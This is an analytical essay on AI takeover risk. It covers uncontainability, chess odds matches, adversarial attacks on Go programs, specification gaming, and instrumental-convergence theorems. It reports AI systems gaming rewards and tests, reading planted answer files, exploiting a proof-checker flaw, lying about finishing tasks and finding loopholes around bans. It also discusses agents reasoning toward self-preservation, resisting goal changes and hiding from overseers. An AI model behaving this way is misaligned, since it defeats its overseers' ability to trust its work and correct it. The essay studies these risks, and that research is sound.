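An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a strong chess program. It is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who can't imagine everything it might do with its pieces, but easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't knock the board over.

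Anyone who learns a few rules can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even the most intelligent player imaginable can only draw against them. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, uncontainability requires a "rich" problem, meaning one where more thinking keeps turning up better solutions. A problem can be hard without being rich. For example, a fair lottery is hard to win, but a genius who studied it for a year would pick no better numbers than anyone else. Even noughts and crosses stops being simple if a player can pay a bystander to distract the opponent, as Arbital's entry on uncontainability notes. The game is then a small part of a much richer situation. This is a worry for any plan to keep an AI safe by giving it a narrow task, although the AI would need some way to reach the bystander.

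The entry also describes a strong form, in which the agent knows facts that people don't. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would understand a plan to run river water over the walls. But they wouldn't recognize a drawing of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, however long they studied it, because it relies on physics that nobody had discovered. People facing such an agent can't list its options or say with much confidence where its abilities end.

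Strong uncontainability would make most forecasts useless. It is plausible for an AI that has done a great deal of its own scientific research, but much less so for the agents in the newer scenarios, which mostly get their way by giving good advice and running businesses. People may not foresee which business an agent would run, but they would recognize it as a business if they saw it.

An agent can also be hard to predict without being smarter than the people trying to predict it. If it looks for solutions where people seldom look, as machine learning systems often do, its plans may surprise people who are more capable overall. Vinge's principle gives no reason to expect such an agent to win.

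### What a knight is worth

*Advanced agent properties* moves quickly from board games to the real world. A superhuman Go player might beat the best human even after giving them a two-stone head start. Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful enough AI might similarly turn $1,000 into a fortune on the stock market in a month, or defeat the world's combined armies with one piece of laboratory equipment and a 72-hour head start. Whether skill can make up for a disadvantage depends on how large each is, and people have measured this in chess.

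In "odds" games, the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, tried this against Stockfish, an engine rated about 3550. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives him one chance in 1.3 million. When Stockfish played without its queen, he lost only one game in ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the time. Removing a rook helped him much less. He lost about 20 games before his first draw and needed about 30 more to get a win. The rook starts in a corner and does little until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually made up for the missing piece.

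titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity's position to that of an amateur facing a grandmaster. If a missing queen lets an amateur beat the best player in the world, titotal argued, then people might beat a more intelligent AI that they caught early, while they still had the armies and it still needed their electricity. He admitted that the real world has secrets, new technology and changes of side, all of which favour the more intelligent party.

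But Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent. It chooses moves on the assumption that the other side will play perfectly, so when it is a queen down it finds no good way to fight back. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* pointed to Leela, an engine with versions trained on games against a model of human players. These versions play for positions in which people make mistakes. Leela Chess Zero, the volunteer project that develops the engine, has since tested it against some of the best players in the world and describes the tests in *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

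| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time for each human player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | A knight | Fast games | 2 wins, 2 draws, 6 losses |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | A knight | Fast games | 6 wins, 7 draws, 1 loss |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | A knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Lost the match |
| Players in the world's top 50, 2025 | A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
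| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Jeffery Xiong, early 2026 | A queen, for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost by 14 points to 20 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating. The main change between their matches was that Leela switched from an ordinary network to one specialized for odds games. Nine months of work on exploiting human mistakes turned Leela's clear loss into a clear win, even though it still started without a knight. The extra knight that had been enough for a top grandmaster in March was no longer enough by Christmas, at least in fast games.

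Benjamin, a former US champion, was rated well below both of them and won with an hour for each game. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the odds project, congratulated him in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) but thought the match had been close. Comparing the rook games, Kaufman estimated that the slow time limit was worth about 600 rating points to the human side. He also estimated that, for an even match in slow chess, a player would need a rating of about 2400 if Leela gives up a rook and 2600 if it gives up a knight.

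Time matters so much because Leela keeps the position complicated until its opponent makes a mistake. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook ahead beat it with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by the chess site Lichess, and some players lost despite scoring above 90%. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost 14 to 2 when Leela started without a knight and 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook. Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that he had expected the bigger handicap to help more. An AI that finished its work overnight would leave its overseers short of time, like Nakamura rather than Benjamin.

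The people who win tend to do the opposite and simplify the game. titotal began with 39 points' worth of pieces against 30. If both sides exchanged all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, so his lead would grow from 30% to 50%, and there would be fewer tricks to fall for. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. Once it had few pieces left, he could check every move available to it. In Yudkowsky's terms, he had made Leela containable by making the game less rich, which is roughly the idea behind a sandbox.

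These results probably make Leela look a little better than it is because, as *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out, people who win easily tend to stop or move on to a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing often carry on. With a large enough handicap, any player should expect to beat it. In Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the version without a queen performed at a rating between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit. So the club player who could hope to win one game in 5,600 from an equal start would have had a roughly even chance with a queen's advantage and plenty of time.

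### Losing to a beginner's trick

Odds games handicap the stronger side, but researchers have also beaten superhuman Go programs from an equal start. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world. Their program was bad enough at Go that human amateurs beat it easily, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

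The attacking program won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the ring, a mistake that a decent human player would not make. The trick also worked on other leading Go programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

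Someone who applied Vingean uncertainty to those games would have predicted the wrong winner. KataGo had a huge advantage by every ordinary measure, its goal was clear, and Go involves no chance. But its rating came from games against opponents who were trying to play well, and those games almost never reached the positions it played badly. A rating averages results over the opponents a player has met, so it can be high despite a weakness that none of them looked for.

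In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the trick, putting it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the existing attacks, but the researchers could still beat all three by training new attackers against them. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

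The KataGo result shows that a much smarter system may have a stupid weakness, but overseers may struggle to exploit one in a rogue AI. The attackers found KataGo's weakness by playing an enormous number of games against a fixed copy that could not learn from losing. Overseers can test an AI this way before they release it, but once an agent is loose they may get only a few attempts. A strong defence built by overseers could also have a hidden weakness, and a fairly weak AI that happened on the right trick might get past it.

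### Why the argument does not pick a winner

It follows from the meaning of "smarter" that people can't predict all of a smarter agent's moves. But this doesn't imply that the agent will win. RandomBlue, which picks its chess moves at random, is also unpredictable, and it loses. People are confident that Deep Blue and Stockfish will win because those programs have won a great many games.

We can be equally confident that a rogue AI would succeed only if we know that its advantage is in the field that decides the outcome. Today's AI systems have uneven abilities, and a plan that needs several of them can fail because of the weakest one. If we assume that the AI is better than people at everything that matters, we have assumed most of what we wanted to prove.

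Predicting that a rogue AI will succeed also requires knowing its goal and that the goal won't change. Deep Blue's programmers specified its goal, and nobody doubted that Kasparov wanted to win, though if he had secretly bet against himself, his skill would have made the usual prediction of a win less reliable. Developers can't read off the goals that today's models have learned in training, as with the agent that kept running to where the coin used to be. If nobody knows an AI's goal, nobody can tell what its success would look like, except that it would probably involve means that are useful for almost any goal.

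Finally, skill has to decide the outcome. In chess, only skill can decide it, because the rules give both sides the same pieces and let nobody else interfere. Outside chess, an excellent plan may fail because a helper falls ill, or because it depends on a system like the weather, where small errors grow until no planner can predict what will happen. The AI would also rarely start with equal resources. At first people would own nearly all the power stations, factories and computers, while the AI might have speed, numbers, and the advantage that nobody knew a conflict had started. One of titotal's readers made this last point against him, arguing that a superintelligence would not let people find out about the conflict until it had secured victory. That may be right, but it assumes that the AI is better at hiding than people are at looking, which is itself a claim about skill in a particular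 field.

Sceptics of AI takeover sometimes say they can't see how an AI would do it. Vinge's principle is a good answer to them, because a weaker player's failure to find the winning move is poor evidence that there isn't one. But the principle gives no reason to think that there is one. Chess players know roughly what a knight is worth from millions of games played with and without one, but nobody has a comparable figure for an army or an electricity grid.

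## How a search for solutions finds strategies nobody listed

Machine learning systems can surprise more capable people partly because they try far more options.

Suppose an agent can choose among 20 actions at each of 10 steps. That makes 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences. Checking one a second would take more than 300,000 years. Designers don't have to check each one, because they can dismiss many at once. If one of the 20 actions switches the agent off, nobody needs to examine the 500 billion sequences that begin with it. But in practice designers check the few approaches they would use themselves and the mistakes they expect.

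A computer usually doesn't try every sequence either. It tries some, often chosen at random, keeps whichever score best, and tries variations on those. Much of the training of AI agents works this way. The agent attempts a task many times, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Planning is a smaller search, in which an agent compares several courses of action before taking one. Both kinds of search select options by score, whether or not a person would have considered them.

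OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. But the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

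This was reward hacking, and better scoring rules can't rule it out in general. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) proves a theorem about agents that can adopt any behaviour, including ones that choose between actions at random. If the score ranks these behaviours even slightly differently from the designers' real goal, there is some way to raise the score while doing worse on the goal, unless the score or the goal is the same for every behaviour and therefore useless. The theorem doesn't imply that a search will find such a behaviour, and a safe score can exist when an agent has only a limited set of behaviours to choose from.

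### Breeding programs

Researchers in digital evolution have run into this problem for decades. They start with a population of random candidates, such as designs for a walking robot, and score each one with a formula. Then they copy the best candidates with small random changes, and repeat for many generations. The algorithm doesn't look ahead, and most of the candidates can't plan. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose results surprised them.

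In 1994 Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could walk, so he scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over. Another team used evolution to repair a faulty program for sorting numbers, and tested whether the output was in order. The evolved program always produced an empty list, which passed the test because it had nothing out of order. A third experiment compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, after which every program got a perfect score.

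William Punch's team worked with physicists to find arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy. The team's search algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, the team asked why the physicists' model hadn't ruled that out. The physicists corrected the model, the algorithm broke a different law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

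Some of the surprises were good solutions. One team wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so they used an algorithm to search for the fastest way to walk for each possible combination of foot use. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground, but the algorithm flipped it onto its back and had it walk on its elbows.

These stories show that a search can find loopholes without understanding what a loophole is. We can't use them to estimate how common such cases are, because the organizers asked for surprising cases and then picked the best from 90 submissions.

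### Hide-and-seek and move 37

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, two teams of simulated agents played in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored when no seeker could see them, seekers scored when they could see a hider, and nobody got points for using the objects. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes six stages of play. At first the agents ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area.

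The researchers thought this would be the last stage. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to push a box up to a locked ramp, climb onto it, and ride it across the floor to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before building. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* reports that the researchers did not know their environment allowed some of these strategies.

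A search can also find surprising solutions that people welcome. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the experts and helped it win. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) puts this move on the same spectrum as the behaviour of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The arm earned points for the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the block upside down. The main difference is that AlphaGo was scored on winning, which is exactly what its designers wanted, so an unexpected way to win was welcome. The arm's score only roughly matched what its designers wanted.

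### Forbidding one shortcut

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why forbidding an unwanted strategy often leads an AI to the most similar one that is still allowed. In its example, programmers build an AI to make people happy and discover that it plans to give them heroin. When they penalize heroin, the AI switches to cocaine. They then penalize every known drug, and it starts to research a new one. When they forbid it to administer drugs, it plans to pay people to administer them.

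Suppose heroin scores 100 on the AI's measure of happiness, cocaine 98, and telling jokes 20. A 100-point penalty on heroin brings it down to zero but leaves cocaine at 98, still far ahead of jokes. Options similar to a high-scoring one usually score well too, for the same reason.

Designers will need an endless series of patches only if three conditions hold. The system must be searching for whatever meets some standard, the field must be too complicated for anyone to list the strategies similar to a banned one, and the designers must be unable to define exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because a designer who bans the centre square can check that none of the other eight is equivalent to it. Chess is very complicated, but it doesn't meet the third, because the designers of a chess program can define a win.

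Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jumped, scoring them on how high their centre of gravity rose, and some just grew into tall towers. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started out lowest, and got creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell head first so that the foot swung up. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame, and found that damaged warships could swap places with supply ships at the rear. The organizers changed the rules. A reader's comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes Lenat as writing that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. Under one of the new rules, Eurisko had a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

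Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented on the Arbital entry that he didn't expect this to be a problem in practice. He agreed that an AI with a badly chosen goal and a list of exceptions was "totally doomed", so he thought reasonable people would build something else. A reader of the other post asked why an advanced AI would conclude that breaking blue vases is acceptable after being told off for breaking a white one, when a child wouldn't. Today's language models are in some ways much closer to the child than to Eurisko, because they can usually explain what an instruction is for, but a model that understands the purpose of a rule might still look for a way around it.

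### How often current models cheat

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested this on 89 programming tasks. For each task, they put the correct solution and the grading tests in a folder the agent could find, and automatically recorded whether the agent opened the files. They ran five leading models without a warning and with four increasingly specific warnings. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model opened the files.

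| Model | No warning | "There may be a shortcut; avoid it" | "There may be a leak; avoid it" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 23 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45 | 25 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 | 60 | 52 | 7 | 16 |

The first column probably makes the models look worse than they were. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the solution and offered to start again without it.

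The second column better matches the position of real overseers, who can ask an agent not to cheat but don't know which shortcuts exist. When asked not to cheat, four of the models cheated about half as often as before, and Gemini cheated more. Explicit bans worked much better, though not perfectly. One GLM-5.2 agent, told not to read the folder's contents, had already run two of the programs in it and reasoned that the ban covered reading but not running. This is a small example of a nearest unblocked strategy. The test may have missed others, because it recorded only the use of the planted files and would have counted an agent as honest if it found a different shortcut instead.

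In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard programming tasks in a sandbox with no internet access and no leaked answers. Nearly all of them tried at some point to find the official solution instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks. They searched the project's records first and then elsewhere on the machine. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only suspicious search Gui judged to be normal engineering. Gui argues that the others had learned a shortcut during training, in environments where answers did leak, and that the behaviour is "not a sign of intelligence". That would explain why they kept looking where there was nothing to find, although Gui did not examine how the companies had trained them.

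How often a model cheats depends on the test. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rates run from 0% to 13.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 is one of the models at 0%. In *SpecBench* (2026), the same model cheats in 84% of its attempts on one set of programming tasks. Roth and his co-authors also ran four of their models on two older benchmarks. All four cheated on at most 2% of the tasks in one and on 78–100% in the other, where the tests contradicted the instructions, so passing required cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which used 21 text games, likewise found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

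Task difficulty explains some of this variation. A model gains little from a shortcut when the honest approach works, but a shortcut may be the only way to score when honest attempts keep failing. The research group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one very hard task, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed small models through training and found that two of them began to cheat when their real performance stopped improving. In other models, real performance fell as the cheating began, though the cheating may have caused the fall.

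Newer models don't necessarily cheat less. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI found GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for its predecessor. Cheating can also have consequences outside a test. The break-in at Hugging Face began with agents cheating on a cybersecurity exercise, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

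### A hundred mathematicians

When many agents work on the same problems, only one has to find a loophole. If each of 100 agents had an independent 1% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. Google DeepMind saw what could happen after an agent finds one when, in 2026, it had 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work on 71 mathematics problems with a message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs. It told the agents not to cheat and warned them that cheating would earn no credit. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the results in his newsletter (Clark, in *Import AI 472*).

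After about an hour, the agents had solved 37 problems properly. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. The agent's false proof went into the library, where other agents could read it, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems, including some open questions in mathematics.

Nine of the agents used the flaw without hesitation, and five more joined in after holding back at first. Some agents had seen false proofs pass and decided that the warning was a bluff. Honest work was also a losing strategy, because each problem disappeared from the list as soon as any agent's proof was accepted. Another 24 agents refused to cheat and tried to stop the others. They filed bug reports, suggested repairs and complained on the message board, where one wrote, "This conference is a sham!" One stopped working in protest. None of this had any effect,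 because nobody was monitoring the complaints channel and the agents couldn't remove false proofs themselves.

The other 62 agents never noticed the flaw. Of the 38 that knew about it, nearly two-thirds refused to use it, which is a better record than one would expect from the final score. All 100 were copies of the same model with the same instructions. Someone who had tested a single copy might have predicted cheating or honesty, but probably not a collective protest.

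### Familiar kinds of surprise

Many of these surprises look alike in hindsight. Lehman and colleagues sort theirs into four groups: scores that didn't capture the real aim, bugs in software or hardware, good solutions that nobody expected, and results that resembled living things. Krakovna and colleagues add cases in which an agent fools a human judge, such as a robot hand that seemed to be holding an object because it hovered between the object and the camera. They also warn that an agent might tamper with the reward itself.

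If the classes are familiar, designers can defend against a whole class without predicting its next member. There were no answers for the models to find, so Gui did not need to guess where each would look. Charles Ofria had a similar experience with digital evolution. He wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each new mutant separately and deleted the fast ones. The programs evolved to stop copying during the test. He changed the test, and they evolved a way to pass it some of the time. He succeeded by deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors in normal running, however it did so. Gemini's results in the table also support this approach, since a ban on solutions and tests worked better than a ban on the folder that held them, but the difference is only 6 runs against 14 and may be chance.

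But some classes are too broad to be much use. The hide-and-seek researchers could have known that agents exploit errors in simulated physics and still not have thought of riding on a box. Krakovna and colleagues say that designers' false assumptions are often details that "simply never occurred to the designer", and nobody can put those on a checklist. Loopholes also seem more obvious than they were once somebody has explained them, and Lehman and colleagues ask their readers to allow for this.

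Some of the surprises seem to come from inattention. In one experiment on learning, food and poison always alternated, so the simulated animals did well by eating every second item without looking at it. A colleague might have spotted that flaw in an afternoon. Other surprises are harder to explain by inattention. In the arcade game Q*bert, an evolved player found a bug that raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million, and the game's original developers hadn't known about it after decades of play. Move 37 surprised experts who had spent their lives studying Go.

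Greater intelligence doesn't explain most of these cases either. AlphaGo was better than people at Go, but the hide-and-seek agents ran on a network of only 1.6 million numbers and could only play hide-and-seek. They found the box trick because they played hundreds of millions of games. A surprising strategy is therefore weak evidence that the system is smarter than its designers. More capable systems may still make the problem worse because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a good algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a poor one would miss.

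A rogue AI on the internet couldn't search the way the seekers did, because they lost nothing when an idea failed and could start the next game at once. An agent that tries a bad idea with a real bank account may lose the account and alert its overseers, so it would have to do most of its searching in advance, by planning or by practising somewhere safe. It might also bring habits from training, as Gui thinks the programming models did when they looked for answers to tasks they had never seen.

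## What can be predicted: the pull toward resources and continued operation

A club player who can't guess a chess engine's next move can still predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing. The queen helps with almost any plan for winning, so the player doesn't need to know the engine's plan. Writers on rogue AI reason similarly. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can foresee the best route open to an AI like Sable, but they still have it seek money and computers early on.

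*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to predict the aims of an AI whose thinking people can't follow. If its designers gave it the goal they intended, it will pursue that goal. If they copied it from a human brain, it may keep human motives. If nobody knows its goal, people can ask what would be useful for almost any goal. Only the last method is much help with a rogue AI, which is already acting against its designers' intentions and probably wasn't copied from a brain.

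### Four aims that suit most goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument a few years earlier in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He warned that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm, because advanced systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless people design them carefully. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom accepted the idea but disliked the word because it suggests an urge. Most people, for example, fill out their tax returns without any urge to, because failing to do so would interfere with everything else they want.

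Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same means because those means suit so many goals. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (something an agent pursues for its own sake). A highly intelligent AI could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach, and its intelligence would not make it see that goal as pointless.

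**Resources.** An agent that forecasts a shop's sales can test twice as many forecasts with a second server. Even an agent with a modest goal may seek more resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32, then check again, and it would never stop if checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. But acquiring resources usually has some downside, and an agent may leave them alone if the downsides outweigh the benefits or if powerful rivals already hold them.

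If someone switches an agent off on Tuesday, it can't deliver a report on Friday. An agent that aims to deliver the report therefore has a reason to keep running, even if it places no value on its own survival. But software can run in several places at once, and Bostrom points out that an agent with copies elsewhere may accept losing one, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

**Unchanged goals.** Suppose an agent's goal is to protect old forests, and its owner plans to retrain it to sell timber. The agent can expect fewer forests to survive if it is retrained, so it has a reason to prevent the retraining. But an agent might accept a new goal in some cases, for example to show a rival that it will keep its side of a bargain. The two AIs in *AI 2027* do roughly this with their treaty.

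**Better knowledge.** An agent that books train tickets does better if it knows about next week's strike. In standard models of decision-making, free information never makes a good decision-maker worse off on average, because the decision-maker can ignore whatever doesn't help. But a fact that couldn't change any decision is no use to the agent, so the value of information is no reason to expect general curiosity. Even intelligence isn't always worth maintaining. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain.

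### One room against three

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

An agent comes to a fork, with one room on the left and a hallway to three rooms on the right. It must choose one room and stay there. Each room has a reward, a number for how well it serves the agent's goal. The agent knows the four rewards but we don't, so we treat them as independent draws from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The agent picks the room with the highest reward, which is equally likely to be any of the four, so it goes right three times in four.

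The agent can behave this way without valuing freedom. It goes to the room that best serves its goal, which is usually on the side with more rooms. If the single room on the left stands for being switched off, and the rooms on the right stand for things the agent could do while running, most goals favour staying on. With n rooms on the right, the chance that a goal favours staying on is n/(n + 1), or 99.9% for 999 rooms.

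Turner and his co-authors define an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect starting from situation s, and R(s) is the reward for already being there, which the agent can't affect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the room on the left has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. (With another distribution, this number would usually differ from the three-in-four chance of going right.)

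The theorem doesn't require the rewards to come from any particular distribution. Suppose they are 10, 5, 2 and 1, and the 10 is in the room on the left. This agent will go left, but 18 of the 24 ways to shuffle the rewards among the rooms put the 10 in one of the three rooms on the right. Turner and colleagues proved that when the options on one side include a copy of those on the other, at least as many shuffles favour the larger side as the smaller. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open. So under most scoring rules, including absurd ones, the best long-run policy avoids the ghost.

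This result is about an idealized agent. The agent behaves optimally in a world with a finite number of states, and its goal consists of rewards for being in particular states. The options must have the right symmetry, which is most likely where a choice can't be undone. Every shuffle of the rewards counts equally. The result about shutdown also requires a patient agent. If our agent cared only about its next step, it would compare the room on the left with the hallway itself and go each way half the time.

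The move that leads to more power is not always the best one for most goals. In a small example in the paper, it is best for only a third of them. Turner and his co-authors conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents will tend to gather resources at others' expense. They also state that their mathematics does not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Robbing a bank

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, set out his objections in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He accepts that power would help with many goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, let alone enough of it that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares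 about other people and the law. An AI might also have several goals, some of which might rule out taking power.

He thinks language models are fairly likely to be like this because they understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence against the crudest stories, but a sensible answer in a conversation doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour over a long task. For example, the programming models that opened hidden answer files after being asked to avoid shortcuts could presumably have explained what was wrong with cheating.

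The bank example is a strong objection to the claim that most AIs would try to take over. It is weaker against predictions about an AI that has already gone rogue, since that AI's other goals have failed to restrain it. Such an AI could want to keep running, or to have its own server, without wanting to rule the world. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that an AI bent on disempowering people would resist being switched off from the claim that we should expect such an AI. He objects that Turner's theorem supports the first claim when the argument needs support for the second.

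Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two. He finds some truth in the thesis but thinks it may not predict much, because we often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power until we know what it wants. The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, so it may be less useful for forecasting a rogue AI's first steps, when the AI would be at its weakest.

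### Counting sheep

Thorstad also objects to counting outcomes. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states where the agent does only harmless things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the four-room example, suppose we split the room on the left into ten that differ only in their wallpaper. If we draw a separate reward for each room, the agent now goes left 10 times in 13.

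If this would work on a real AI, the danger is easy to fix. If it wouldn't, because any sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike, then we can't conclude much from the number of states, including the fact that being switched off is only one of them. The best reply is that we should count only differences that matter to the goals an AI might really have. A delivery robot can deliver parcels in many ways, but it delivers none while it is off, whatever other details change. I think this reply works for most useful jobs, but it relies on knowing what the jobs are like, and the theorem was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

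Thorstad's remaining objection is to the shuffling of values among outcomes. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the things he could do creates many more shuffles that would make him do wrong, without making him more dangerous. Training, like upbringing, doesn't assign values at random. But it can still go wrong in a consistent direction, as it did with the agent that learned to run to the coin's usual place, and nobody can tell by reasoning alone how often the mistakes will be harmless.

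### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia, to whom each possible course of history has its own random value. If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to seize the world's power stations. With three options, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each.

Gallow does find three biases. First, Sia leans toward options that leave less to chance, because the value of an uncertain option is an average over its possible outcomes, and an average is seldom the highest value available. Second, she leans toward keeping her desires. In his simplest example, keeping them lets her choose the better of two outcomes, while changing them commits her to a third, so she keeps them about two times in three, by the same arithmetic as in the rooms example. Third, she leans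 toward options that give her more choices later, as our agent did at the fork.

Gallow finds no general bias toward survival or resources. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette. Each round of roulette has a one-in-six chance of killing her, and if she survives she faces the same choice again. The bias toward options that leave more choices later favours roulette, although someone who played ten rounds would have only a 16% chance of surviving. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

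The best reply is that nobody would build Sia. Her favourite history could be one in which she stops working after a minute, and no company would pay for that. Companies train agents to finish long jobs, and an agent usually can't finish one if it is off or has run out of computing power. Such agents would again have reasons to survive and acquire resources, but the thesis would then depend on what training produces rather than on intelligence alone. Gallow would probably not object, since he ends by asking for evidence about which desires future AI systems will have.

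### Turner's second thoughts

Turner came to doubt that his theorem describes trained models. He wrote in online discussions that he had been wrong to defend the study of optimal policies, and wished someone had talked him out of it before he spent thousands of hours on it. Training rewards whatever scores well at the time, and it stops long before it reaches the best possible behaviour. Evolution also favoured whatever worked at the time, and it didn't give people the best possible brain for leaving descendants. That brain would probably contain a vast amount of knowledge at birth, but this doesn't help anyone predict what a real baby will do.

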